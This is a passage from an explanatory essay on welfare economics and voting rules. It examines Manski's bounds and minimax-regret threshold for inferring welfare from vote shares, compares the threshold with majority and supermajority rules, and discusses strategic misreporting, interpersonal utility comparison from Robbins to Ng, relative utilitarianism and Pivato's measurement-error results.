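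Unequal votes may also seem to rank some citizens above others, an objection raised by Kolodny and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people with different voting weights can still relate to one another as equals. This is easier to believe if the weights change with the issue. Someone who has ten votes on a road beside their home and one vote on a road across town isn't permanently superior to anyone. If the same people always had more votes, the objection would be much stronger.

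There is some evidence that people accept weighted votes. In the experiments in *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts* (Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell 2011), participants considered an imaginary city voting on a construction project. As Berndt Rasmussen reports, they preferred rules that gave more votes to residents with higher stakes. But the experimenters told them what those stakes were, measured by changes in apartment values or distance from the site. In a real dispute, residents would argue about which of these measures to use.

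Weights are therefore safest when they depend on facts anyone can check, such as an address, and when a group adopts them before it knows which proposals will come up. People asked to report their own stakes would be tempted to exaggerate, unless they had to give something up to claim more votes.

Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, suggests citizens could instead keep equal votes and consider other people's stakes when deciding how to vote. In the 60 to 40 example, the proposal would fail by 51 to 49 if 11 supporters voted against it because they decided the opponents' losses mattered more than their own gains. No official would have to set the weights, but people would have to be willing to vote against their own interests and able to judge how much others stand to lose.

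## The case for treating a vote as partial evidence of welfare

Whether officials hand out extra votes or voters consider one another's losses, someone has to estimate how much a proposal will change people's lives before it is adopted. A group knows far more about its present situation. It can ask people how well off they are now, and it can count votes. Manski works out what these two kinds of evidence imply about welfare under the proposal. They give only a range of possible values, so he also asks how a utilitarian should choose given that range.

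The method comes from Manski's earlier work in statistics. Researchers see how patients fare under the treatment they received, but never how the same patients would have fared under another one. Economists have often filled such gaps with strong assumptions that yield an exact answer, and in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) describes a concern about whether those answers are credible. Partial identification instead uses weaker assumptions and reports only the range of answers that they and the data allow. Manski's 1990 article "Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects" took this approach, and the voting paper extends it by regarding B as a treatment that nobody has received yet. *Social Choice and Welfare* published the voting paper in 2025, according to Manski's curriculum vitae (2026). The paper has had little public criticism so far, and in December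 2025 the EconPapers index listed no works that cite it.

### What the group knows

As in the 60 to 40 example, the model has everyone vote for the policy that leaves them better off. Manski also assumes that the group knows how well off people are under A. He places no limit on how much B might change anyone's welfare, except that it must stay on the scale from 0 to 1.

Health economists have ways to measure present utility. Manski cites a review of one, the time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks someone how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years in their present health. If the answer is seven, their utility is 0.70.

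A vote then adds one fact about each person. If someone now at 0.70 votes for B, their utility under B must be between 0.70 and 1, and if they vote against B, it must be between 0 and 0.70.

### The range of possible welfare

Let W(A) and W(B) be welfare under the two policies. Let s be the average present utility of the proposal's supporters and o that of its opponents.

1. Welfare now is the average over both sides: W(A) = p·s + (1 − p)·o.
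2. In the worst case, supporters gain next to nothing and opponents fall to 0. Welfare under B is then p·s.
3. In the best case, supporters rise to 1 and opponents lose next to nothing. Welfare under B is then p + (1 − p)·o.

So the bound on the proposal's welfare is

p·s ≤ W(B) ≤ p + (1 − p)·o

Suppose everyone is now at 0.70 and 60% vote for B. Then W(B) is at least 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and at most 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88. Before the vote, W(B) could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the vote has ruled out more than half of the possible values.

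But the remaining range always includes W(A). The lower end counts only the supporters' present utility, so it can't be more than W(A). The upper end keeps the opponents' present utility and raises every supporter to 1, so it can't be less. The ballots would be the same even if B changed each person's utility by only one part in a million, in the direction of their vote, and welfare would then hardly change.

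A group therefore can't tell from a 60% vote, or even a 95% vote, which policy produces more welfare. It can tell only if the vote is unanimous. This result is why Manski objects to calling concordance a mild assumption.

How wide the range is depends on who votes which way. Here are three populations with the same average utility and the same 60% vote:

| Supporters now | Opponents now | Range for W(B) | Midpoint |
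|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.65 |

The range is narrowest in the last row because supporters at 0.90 have little room to gain and opponents at 0.40 have less to lose. The midpoint is the same in every row, and adding the two ends and halving the result shows why:

½ · [p·s + p + (1 − p)·o] = ½·W(A) + ½·p

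The terms with s and o combine into W(A), which is present welfare. The midpoint is therefore halfway between W(A) and the vote share p, so it exceeds W(A) exactly when p does.

This is convenient when the ballot is secret. The group may know that average utility is 0.70 and that 60% voted for B without knowing whether the supporters are the better-off or the worse-off people. It has to allow for every possibility, so its range is the widest in the table, 0.30 to 1.00, but the midpoint is still 0.65.

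### Maximin, minimax regret and Bayesian choice

A cautious planner might use maximin, applied to uncertainty instead of to the worst-off person, and choose the policy whose lowest possible welfare is higher. Welfare under A is certain, and the lowest possible welfare under B is below it unless the vote is unanimous. For example, if everyone is now at 0.70 and 99 people out of 100 vote for B, the lowest possible welfare under B is 0.693, so maximin keeps A. A group that used this rule would almost never change anything, because a single objection would always be enough to keep A.

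Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is also based on bad outcomes, but these include missed opportunities. Regret is the welfare a group loses by choosing one policy when the other was better. The planner finds the largest possible regret for each policy and picks the policy with the smaller one.

- If the group keeps A, its regret is largest when B would have reached the top of the range. That regret is p·(1 − s), which is everything the supporters could have gained.
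- If the group adopts B, its regret is largest when B falls to the bottom of the range. That regret is (1 − p)·o, which is everything the opponents have.

The planner adopts B when p·(1 − s) is larger than (1 − p)·o. Adding p·s to both sides turns this into

p > p·s + (1 − p)·o = W(A)

Manski shows that the group should adopt the proposal if its vote share exceeds the group's present welfare, W(A). Majority rule compares the vote share with one half instead, so the two rules coincide when W(A) is 0.50. The proposal needs a larger share than one half if W(A) is higher, and a smaller share if it is lower.

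A Bayesian planner can reach the same threshold by assigning probabilities to the possible values of W(B) and adopting B if its expected welfare is higher than W(A). If that expected value is the midpoint of the range, the planner adopts B exactly when p exceeds W(A). This is the case whenever the probabilities are symmetric around the midpoint, such as when every value in the range is equally likely.

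The Bayesian version makes the assumption behind the threshold easier to see. Expecting the midpoint is like expecting each supporter to move halfway from their present utility to 1, and each opponent to move halfway to 0. For people now at 0.70, that means an average gain of 0.15 and an average loss of 0.35. The break-even vote share is then 0.35/0.50, or 70%, which equals W(A).

The changes don't have to be that large. If supporters moved only a tenth of the way to 1 and opponents a tenth of the way to 0, the gain would be 0.03, the loss would be 0.07, and the break-even share would still be 70%. The share stays the same as long as both sides move by the same fraction of the distance open to them.

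People who already live well plausibly have more to lose than to gain from a proposal that could remake their lives. This is much less plausible for a change in library opening hours. A vote can't show whether the assumption is true. Given the same ballots, a Bayesian who expected gains and losses of equal size would side with the majority whatever the level of present welfare.

### Two votes that the threshold reverses

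In each of these cases, everyone has the same present utility:

| | Welfare now 0.70, 60% in favour | Welfare now 0.30, 40% in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Range for W(B) | 0.42 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.58 |
| Midpoint | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Largest regret from keeping A | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Largest regret from adopting B | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Choice by the threshold | A | B |
| Choice by majority rule | B | A |

In the better-off group, each of the 60 supporters can gain at most 0.30, or 18 in total. Each of the 40 opponents can lose as much as 0.70, or 28 in total. The group keeps A because the opponents, though fewer, have more at risk. In the worse-off group, the 60 opponents can lose at most 18 in total, while the 40 supporters can gain as much as 28, so the group adopts B although most of its members voted against it.

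This takes intensity into account without asking people how strongly they feel. A person's present utility limits how much they could gain or lose, and the threshold depends on how those limits compare. The limits are a crude substitute for the actual stakes, since someone who could lose a great deal may lose almost nothing.

### When the threshold picks the worse policy

In the original 60 to 40 example, the threshold leads the group to keep A and avoid a drop in average welfare from 0.70 to 0.69. Suppose the 60 supporters would each gain 0.20 and the 40 opponents would each lose 0.05. The total gain would be 12 and the total loss 2, so the proposal would raise average welfare from 0.70 to 0.80. The threshold would still lead the group to keep A, even though the majority supported the better policy.

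No adjustment to the threshold can fix this. Present welfare and the vote share are the same in both examples, so any rule that uses only those numbers will choose the same option in both and be wrong in one. The threshold is a way to limit the damage from not knowing the likely gains and losses, and a group that can learn more about them should use what it learns.

The opposite mistake is more troubling. Suppose 100 people are all at 0.30, and B would raise the welfare of 40 of them by 0.05 and lower that of the other 60 by 0.10. B's vote share of 0.40 is above present welfare, so the group adopts B. Average welfare falls to 0.26, even though most people voted against B.

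Voters' own mistakes cause other errors. If 15 opponents of the original proposal wrongly expected to gain from it, it would receive 75% of the vote, enough to pass under either majority rule or the 70% threshold.

Abstention widens the range because we can't infer whether B would raise or lower a non-voter's utility. If everyone's current utility is 0.70 and 48 people vote for B, 32 vote against it and 20 abstain, W(B) could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.90.

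A less obvious problem arises when people's votes reflect something the survey doesn't measure. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski considers people who care about equality as well as their own prosperity. Under certain conditions, they work and spend just as selfish people would, because one person's choices don't noticeably change the distribution of income. But they might give up some of their own prosperity for greater equality when choosing a policy for everyone.

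A voter is in a similar position. Suppose a woman's own life is going well, at 0.90, and she votes for a tax that will lower it to 0.85 because it will help poorer people. A planner with only a health survey and her ballot would wrongly conclude that she'll end up between 0.90 and 1. The planner could avoid the mistake by including her concern for others in the measure of present utility, but the time trade-off covers only her own health.

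### Majority rule and fixed supermajorities compared

Many groups already require more than a bare majority for important changes. The US Senate needs three fifths of its members to end debate on most bills. Such a requirement protects the status quo, as the threshold does in a well-off group, but it does not change with how well off people are.

The following comparison isn't Manski's own, but it takes only a little algebra from his assumptions. Suppose everyone's present utility is w, and a group adopts B whenever p is greater than some quota q. There are two ways for the result to be as bad as possible:

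- The proposal falls just short with a share of q, the group keeps A, and every supporter would have risen to 1. The regret is q·(1 − w).
- The proposal narrowly passes, and every opponent falls to 0. The regret is just under (1 − q)·w.

A quota q can cause regret by blocking good proposals or by passing bad ones, and its worst regret is the larger of the two. Raising q increases the first regret and reduces the second. Both equal w·(1 − w) when q = w, so no other quota has a smaller worst regret.

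With everyone at 0.80, the worst regret is 0.16 under Manski's threshold and up to 0.40 under majority rule. The second figure comes from a proposal that barely passes, gives the winners almost nothing and takes everything from nearly half the group. The same calculation gives these worst regrets for other levels of present utility:

| Everyone's present utility | Threshold at present welfare | Majority rule | Three fifths | Two thirds |
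|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The threshold does best in its own column because minimax regret selects it for that purpose. The figures describe extreme cases and don't show that groups using it would be better off on average. If every proposal changed people's utilities by 0.05 in one direction or the other, majority rule would always make the right choice. A group at 0.80 that used the threshold would then reject every good proposal that got between 50% and 80% of the vote.

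Supermajorities make sense when people already live fairly well. A two-thirds requirement is the best quota for a group whose present welfare is two thirds. It is nearly the best for groups with present welfare between 0.60 and 0.75, where its worst regret is at most about 0.06 above the minimum. Among people who live badly, it does more harm than a simple majority would, because it lets a third of them preserve conditions that most want to escape.

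A practical advantage of a fixed quota is that nobody has to measure welfare before each vote, so there is no measurement to dispute. A prosperous and stable country might reasonably write a two-thirds quota into its constitution and leave it unchanged.

A bare majority is the cautious choice for a group that must set a quota without knowing how well off its members are. If w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst regret for a quota of q approaches q when life is very bad and 1 − q when it is very good. The larger of these is smallest when q is one half. The argument for any other quota therefore depends on how accurately the group can measure its present welfare.

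### A minority that imposes change

The threshold gives its oddest results when people are worst off. If everyone is at 0.10, then 11 people out of 100 can impose a proposal on the other 89, because the 89 can lose at most 8.9 in total while the 11 could gain 9.9. But on the scale that health economists use, zero is death. The planner is therefore allowing for an outcome in which 89 people in poor health die and 11 become perfectly healthy, and counts it as a small improvement because average welfare rises from 0.10 to 0.11. A prioritarian would certainly reject this, and so would most other people.

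In this model, the voters know how the proposal would affect them, and 89 of them have said that it would make their lives worse, though the planner doesn't know by how much. The voters aren't gambling, so the argument that people in desperate conditions have little to lose and should welcome a gamble doesn't apply to them.

The defeated majority also has a complaint that losers of an ordinary vote don't. Waldron's reply to an outvoted citizen can't satisfy them, because the winning side was smaller. The threshold still meets May's condition of anonymity, but it violates neutrality whenever present welfare isn't exactly one half. Someone who values the vote as a sign of equal standing will find a rule that favours the proposal harder to accept than one that favours the status quo. This is because a low threshold lets a minority change things for everybody, while a supermajority requirement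 only stops a majority from changing them.

Some economists would avoid the problem by measuring welfare differently. According to *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025), welfare economists have often objected that the utilitarian sum is sensitive to how strong people's preferences are. The paper applies an alternative called quantile welfare, which ranks people from worst off to best off and judges a policy by the utility of the person at a chosen point, such as the median.

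If everyone starts at the same level of welfare, a majority vote is conclusive evidence of whether the proposal would raise or lower the median. When everyone is at 0.30 and 60% vote against the proposal, 60% would end up below 0.30, so the median must fall. When everyone is at 0.70 and 60% vote in favour, the median must rise. Other quantiles correspond to supermajorities. For example, judging policies by the welfare of the person a third of the way up from the bottom amounts to requiring a two-thirds vote.

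This agreement disappears when people start from different levels. If three people at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 would move to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, two of them support the change, but the median falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Quantile welfare also doesn't protect a small group that loses heavily, since the median is the same whether the losers fall a little or to zero. Someone who objects to majority rule because it doesn't protect such a group has no reason to prefer quantile welfare.

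### Trying the proposal on part of the group

A group doesn't always have to choose one policy for everybody. In his work on medical and social policy, Manski studies a planner who knows only bounds on the welfare that two treatments would produce. He finds that the planner can minimize the largest possible regret by giving some people one treatment and the rest the other.

If everyone's welfare is now 0.70 and 60% vote for B, W(B) could be up to 0.18 above present welfare or 0.28 below it. The largest possible regret is smallest when the share of people placed under B is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 39%. If B turns out as well as possible, the 61% who stayed under A miss an average gain of 0.18, for a regret of about 0.11. If B turns out as badly as possible, the 39% under B lose an average of 0.28, which gives the same regret. Keeping A for everyone could lead to a regret of 0.18.

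Assigning people to policies by lot gives everyone the same chance of each policy, but they end up living under different rules. Manski notes that democracies usually insist on equal outcomes of treatment. For example, Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. Exceptions include jury service, random tax audits, the Vietnam War draft lottery and medical trials. Doctors may assign treatments at random only when they don't know enough to say in advance that one is better, and a divided vote leaves a group similarly unsure about which policy is better.

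Many policies allow a simpler solution. If B can apply to individuals, as a new pension plan can, its supporters can have B while its opponents keep A. Everyone then gets the policy they prefer, and no lottery could do better. Dividing the group at random is useful mainly when a policy has to cover a whole school or district whose members disagree. Such a division is impossible for something like a treaty or a currency.

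A trial also lets people find out what B is like, a benefit the regret calculation ignores. The group can then measure W(B) and compare it directly with W(A). Limiting the minority to a trial partly answers the objection about minorities. If 40% of a badly-off population can impose only a trial in a few districts, the majority risks much less than it would from a permanent change. The protection is weaker when a trial can't be undone, for example if it involves demolishing homes.

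### Understating present welfare

A group that has already measured W(A) can rely on people to vote honestly, as under majority rule, because the threshold is a fixed number. The measurement itself is less reliable. A lower figure for present welfare makes change easier, so people who want the proposal to pass have a reason to say that their lives are worse than they are.

Small lies can sometimes change the outcome. If everyone's true welfare is 0.70 and 60% favour the proposal, it should fail. But if each supporter claimed to be at 0.53, average reported welfare would be just under 0.60, and the proposal would pass. The opponents could reverse this by claiming to be at 0.71.

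If both sides kept exaggerating, every supporter would eventually report 0 and every opponent 1. Reported welfare would then be 1 − p, the opponents' share of the vote. The proposal would pass if p were greater than 1 − p, which is the same as majority rule.

That would be a tolerable outcome, but it requires both sides to be equally dishonest. If only the supporters lied, each claiming to be at 0, a proposal would need just over 41% of the vote to pass in a group that was truly at 0.70. If only the opponents lied, each claiming to be at 1, it would need about 77%. The side with fewer scruples or better organization would have the advantage.

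The group can make lying harder by measuring welfare before anyone knows what the proposal will be, or by using records of health and income instead of people's own reports. Neither is a complete solution. Dissatisfied people can predict that they'll want some kind of change, and an official would still have to decide how much health or income is worth on the common scale. A government that wanted to keep A could also publish a flattering figure. Still, an error of 0.01 in measured welfare moves the threshold by only one percentage point, so a modest error changes the outcome only when the vote is close to the threshold.

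Economists have tried to design surveys that give people less reason to lie. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) propose an "as-if voting mechanism", which uses surveys of well-being to estimate how a policy affects different groups and then recommends a small adjustment to the status quo. A group's gains from misreporting are "second order", meaning that halving a small exaggeration cuts the gain to about a quarter.

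This is an improvement for a government that can adjust a policy gradually, such as by raising a tax slightly. But Benjamin and colleagues treat different groups' well-being scales as not comparable, so their mechanism doesn't produce an average level of welfare for the whole population, which is the number a vote share has to exceed under Manski's threshold.

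## How the common scale changes the answer

Manski's threshold and the utilitarian rule both depend on numbers such as 0.70. To produce such numbers, someone has to decide what counts as 0, what counts as 1, and why a gain of 0.1 for Ann should weigh as much as a loss of 0.1 for Ben. Different decisions can change whether the same proposal is chosen over the status quo.

### Robbins's doubt

Many English economists of the early twentieth century defended redistribution by arguing that the more income a person has, the less an extra pound is worth to them. Moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should therefore raise total utility. Robbins (1932) replied in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that the premise is about one person's choices, while the conclusion compares two people.

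He argued that if we disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another at certain prices, we can ask him or watch what he buys. But asking A and B won't settle a disagreement about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000, because each may claim to feel more than the other. A blood test wouldn't settle it either, because it doesn't measure satisfaction.

Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We might find this hateful, but we couldn't prove it false, any more than we could prove that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction. In the 60 to 40 example, accepting a similar claim about the supporters would raise their total gain from 3 to 30, and the proposal would easily pass the utilitarian test. The vote would still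 be 60 to 40, because each voter compares only their own prospects.

Robbins was happy for people to keep assuming equal capacity. He firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. He objected only when economists presented the assumption as a scientific finding.

### Replies to Robbins

Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that Robbins confused judgements of fact with value judgements. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Ng points out that "Ben loses more than Ann gains" doesn't settle what a group should do. Someone who wanted to minimise total welfare could accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion from a utilitarian's. So the comparison is a subjective judgement of fact, and the value judgement comes in only when someone adds that the group should choose the greater total. Ng also argues that if minds have a physical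 basis, as biological evidence suggests, it must be possible in principle to compare what happens in them.

Ng gives an example in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. You would much rather be bitten by a harmless ant than thrown into a pool of boiling water. Most people would agree that this preference is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's preference for not being bitten by an ant.

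It is hard to doubt this sincerely, so the example is a good answer to anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless. But a planner usually needs a more precise comparison. After a 60 to 40 vote, which option gives the greater total welfare depends on whether the average loss is more or less than one and a half times the average gain, and Ng concedes that precise comparisons are difficult when the differences aren't huge.

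Another reply is to accept Robbins's point and treat equal capacity as an ethical rule. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, take this approach and quote a 1938 article in which Robbins says that the assumption rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". The rule will be wrong about some individuals, but it is better than letting each group argue that its own members feel things more deeply, as the visitor did. Equal capacity still doesn't provide a scale until someone chooses a worst and a best state, so that the distance between them can count the same for everyone.

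### Two scales in use

The quality-adjusted life year sets death at 0 and perfect health at 1. Suppose Ann and Ben both score 0.70 in a time trade-off interview, where each compared a longer life in their present health with a shorter one in perfect health. To treat the two scores as equal, we must also assume that a healthy year is worth the same to Ann, who loves her work and her family, as to Ben, who is lonely and bored.

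A health service has good reason to assume this, because a cure then has the same value whoever receives it. The assumption is less useful for judging a road or a tax, since Ben could lose his home without any change in his health score.

Life-satisfaction ratings cover more, because respondents can take account of anything that matters to them. A typical survey asks people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". Respondents must decide for themselves what a completely satisfying life would be like. Anyone who adds up the answers assumes that a 7 means the same from everyone and that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8.

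Researchers can check whether people use a rating scale the same way by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary people as well as themselves. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues published a test of this kind about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers used the ratings of the imaginary people to correct for how each group used the scale. The test wasn't about life satisfaction, but its results show that whole populations can use the same words differently.

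Other evidence is harder to interpret. Ng cites a study by Philip Brickman and colleagues in which lottery winners were no happier than other people, and people paralysed in all four limbs were only slightly less happy than healthy people. He concludes that people adapt. But someone who has been paralysed may also have changed how they use the scale, so that an 8 now means "good, considering my injury". If so, the ratings understate how much happiness they lost. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the recovery is real.

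People who answer in years of life don't have to interpret verbal labels, but they can still use that scale differently. Someone who refuses on principle to give up any years will score 1 no matter how ill they are. So there is little reason to think people use either scale identically. Differences between individuals may not matter much in a large group, but it does matter if the two sides of a vote use the scale differently.

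### Using the two policies as the ends of the scale

A group that trusts neither scale might try to build one from people's preferences between the policies themselves. Suppose it gives each person's worse policy a score of 0 and their better policy a score of 1. Each supporter of the proposal then has 0 under A and 1 under B, and each opponent has 1 under A and 0 under B. With n people and a vote share of p, the totals are:

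- for B: n·p
- for A: n·(1 − p)

On the common scale, adding up utilities is the same as counting votes. In the 60 to 40 example, B wins by 60 to 40, although it lowers total welfare on the original figures. The new scale multiplies each supporter's gain of 0.05 by 20 and each opponent's loss of 0.10 by 10, so both become 1. This result is not evidence that majorities choose well, because the scale gives everyone the same amount at stake by definition.

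### Relative utilitarianism

The ends of the scale can also come from a longer list of options. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, give each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, use choices between gambles to score the rest, and add up everyone's scores for each option. If Ann thinks A is exactly as good as a 90% chance of her best option and a 10% chance of her worst, A scores 0.90 for her.

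Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by adding a condition of impartiality to Harsanyi's premises. Suppose Ann prefers one prospect, Ben prefers another, and everyone else is indifferent. Under this condition, if Ann's and Ben's preferences are equally strong on the 0 to 1 scale, the two prospects must be equally good. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

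The rule violates Arrow's independence condition, under which the group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens accept this, and weaken the condition so that the strength of people's preferences can count. Knowing that Ann prefers B to A doesn't tell us how strongly she prefers it. We can learn about that only by seeing how she compares A and B with other options. This defence is convincing, and it explains why a scale built from two policies alone shows only how many people prefer each one.

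But the result then depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a third policy, C, to the 60 to 40 example:

| | Supporters' original utility | Opponents' original utility | Supporters' rescaled utility | Opponents' rescaled utility | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 94 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 20 |

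With only A and B on the list, B won by 60 to 40. With C added, A wins by 94 to 60, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and everybody prefers A to C. The supporters would do so badly under C that the difference between A and B now takes up only a tenth of their scale.

In this case the extra option leads the group to the policy with more welfare only by luck. If C is replaced with a policy D that leaves supporters at 0.70 and opponents at 0.10, the opponents' differences shrink and B beats A by about 93 to 40. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result by adding options that nobody wants.

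*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) reports that Arrow called the method "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because of this sensitivity. The paper proposes measuring each person's range only over options that aren't dominated. An option is dominated if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. This excludes C and D, since A dominates both. But with only A and B left, each person's range is again the difference between A and B, and the sum again counts votes. An undominated third option would make the sum more than a count of votes, but the result would then depend on that option.

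Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use a less demanding condition than Arrow's. The relative weight of two people must stay the same if only people's ratings of redundant options change. An option is redundant if everyone considers it equivalent to some gamble over the others. C isn't redundant, since the supporters think it worse than any gamble between A and B, so it can still affect the weights.

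A group could limit manipulation by agreeing on a long list of options before anyone makes a proposal. It could also set the ends of the scale at outcomes that campaigners can't change, such as death and perfect health. But fixed ends create a different problem for Manski's threshold.

### Moving the ends of Manski's scale

If a planner knows everyone's gains and losses on a common scale, it makes no difference where that scale begins and ends. Manski's planner knows only how far people are from the two ends, so moving either end changes the threshold.

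Manski notes that some researchers let people rate very bad health as worse than death, with a score below 0. Suppose the worst possible state is −0.5 and everyone is now at 0.70. They are 1.20 above the bottom of a scale that is 1.50 long, so the threshold is 1.20/1.50, or 80%. In general, it is

(W(A) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If 75% of people vote for the proposal, the two scales lead to opposite choices:

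| Lowest state | Largest regret from keeping A | Largest regret from adopting B | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 | 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 | 70% | B |
| −0.5 | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 | 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.300 | 80% | A |

The people, their present lives and their votes are the same in both rows. The planner has only allowed for a worse disaster.

The threshold also depends on the top of the scale. A person in perfect health can still be poor or lonely, so perfect health isn't the best possible life. If the best possible life scored 1.40 and the worst scored 0, the threshold for this group would be 50%, the same as under majority rule.

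For most proposals, it makes little sense to allow for every possible human condition. A town considering new library hours needn't ask whether the change could leave an opponent in a state worse than death.

### Limits on what a proposal can do

A planner can instead estimate the most that anyone could gain from this particular proposal, G, and the most that anyone could lose from it, L. The following algebra is based on Manski's method, but he does not state its result.

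1. Assume that everyone's present utility leaves room on the scale for a gain of G and a loss of L.
2. If the group keeps A, its regret is largest when every supporter would have gained G. That regret is p·G.
3. If the group adopts B, its regret is largest when every opponent loses L. That regret is (1 − p)·L.
4. The planner therefore adopts B when p·G is greater than (1 − p)·L, or

p > L / (G + L)

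This looks like the break-even vote share, but with the largest possible changes in place of the average ones. It no longer depends on the ends of the scale or on present welfare, so groups with present welfare of 0.30 and 0.70 should use the same threshold for the same proposal.

If G and L are equal, the threshold is one half. So a cautious planner has a reason to follow a bare majority whenever a proposal can't hurt anyone more than it could help someone else. A change to library hours may be like this, if nobody could gain or lose more than 0.02. A road that could help a commuter by at most 0.01 but hurt a resident by as much as 0.30 would need about 97% of the vote.

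Manski's threshold is the special case in which everyone is at the same level, w, and the only limits are the ends of the scale. Then G is 1 − w, L is w, and L/(G + L) equals w. The two cases can be mixed. If G is 0.05, someone at 0.97 can still gain only 0.03, so the planner should use the smaller figure for that person, which raises the vote share the proposal needs.

People will still argue about G and L, and each side has a reason to exaggerate what it might gain or lose. If G is 0.05, raising the estimate of L from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the threshold from one half to two thirds. But the group can at least look at what happened to people near other roads, which is more informative than arguing about the worst state a human being could be in. It still needs a common unit for residents' losses and commuters' gains.

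### Random errors and errors that favour one side

Pivato considers a planner who measures each person's utilities imprecisely and does not know the factor that converts them to the common scale. He assumes that the resulting errors are independent from one person to the next and that, on average, they are neither too high nor too low. In a large enough population, the policy that looks best to the planner will still very probably be the best or close to it.

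He also works out how large the population must be. Let δ be the loss of average welfare that the planner is willing to risk, and r the acceptable chance of losing more than that. It is enough to have

n ≥ 8·(M²·v + e) / (r·δ²)

Here M limits the typical size of people's utilities, v is the largest variance of the conversion factors, and e is the largest variance of the measurement errors. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, v is 1 and e is 5. With a population of 600,000, the planner has a 99% chance of choosing a policy within 0.2 of the best, which is about 1% of the range.

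Errors average out because some overstate the total and others understate it. Suppose an official tosses a coin for each person in the 60 to 40 example and records their change as either zero or twice its true size. With 100 people, the official will wrongly conclude that the proposal raises welfare about 8% of the time. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the official will practically never make this mistake, because the true total is −100 and the typical error in the recorded total is only about 7.

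Suppose the official makes no random errors but overstates every supporter's gain by 40%, recording 0.07 instead of 0.05. With 100 people, recorded gains are 4.2 and losses are 4, so the proposal appears to raise welfare. With 10,000 people, the figures are 420 and 400. Adding people doesn't reduce the average error, because every mistake favours the same side. If there are also random errors, a larger population averages them away, which makes the wrong answer more certain.

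Pivato's assumptions exclude this kind of error. He notes that he can set the average of every conversion factor to 1 without loss of generality by first rescaling each person's units. But a planner could do this only if they already knew how one side's units compare with the other's, which Robbins doubted anyone could know. For voting rules that award points for rankings, Pivato explicitly assumes that strength of feeling doesn't vary systematically with people's preferences.

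His result about relative utilitarianism has the same limitation. He shows that in a large population, relative utilitarianism will probably come close to the greatest total welfare if the true intensities of people's preferences, which rescaling removes, vary independently around the same average. With two policies, relative utilitarianism is majority rule, so his condition means that both sides have the same amount at stake on average, which isn't true in the 60 to 40 example.

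Measurement errors can favour one side. If a proposal divides two language groups, and one group's word for "satisfied" sets a higher standard, every rating from that group will be off in the same direction. If a new building would be hard for disabled people to use, but they have learned to give cheerful ratings, their ratings may understate the harm to them. A planner who measured the effects of a tax in money would overstate the losses of the rich if an extra pound matters less to them.

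A group can't rule out such errors, but it can work out how large one would have to be to change the decision. Here are some of the earlier examples, with the last one scaled to 100 residents:

| Choice | Total gains | Total losses | Factor by which one side must be overstated to reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 to 40 example | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Waste plant | 9.5 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Closing the place of worship | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
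| Taller buildings in Cambridge | 1,000 | 90 | 11 |

Someone who rejects the taller buildings on welfare grounds has to believe that the figures overstate the renters' gains at least elevenfold relative to the homeowners' losses. That is hard to believe when the renters are at risk of losing their homes. An error of a third is much more plausible, so when total gains and losses are as close as 3 and 4, a group that can't agree on a scale can't reliably tell which policy is better for its members.

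## Whether turnout reflects how much people care

A group that can't agree on a scale might let people show how much they care by choosing whether to vote. Ely (1978) thought they already do, writing in *Constitutional Interpretivism* that people whose happiness depends less on the result are "obviously less likely to bother" persuading others or voting themselves. Manski (who dates the article to 1977) reads this as a conjecture that voluntary voting tends to produce utilitarian choices.

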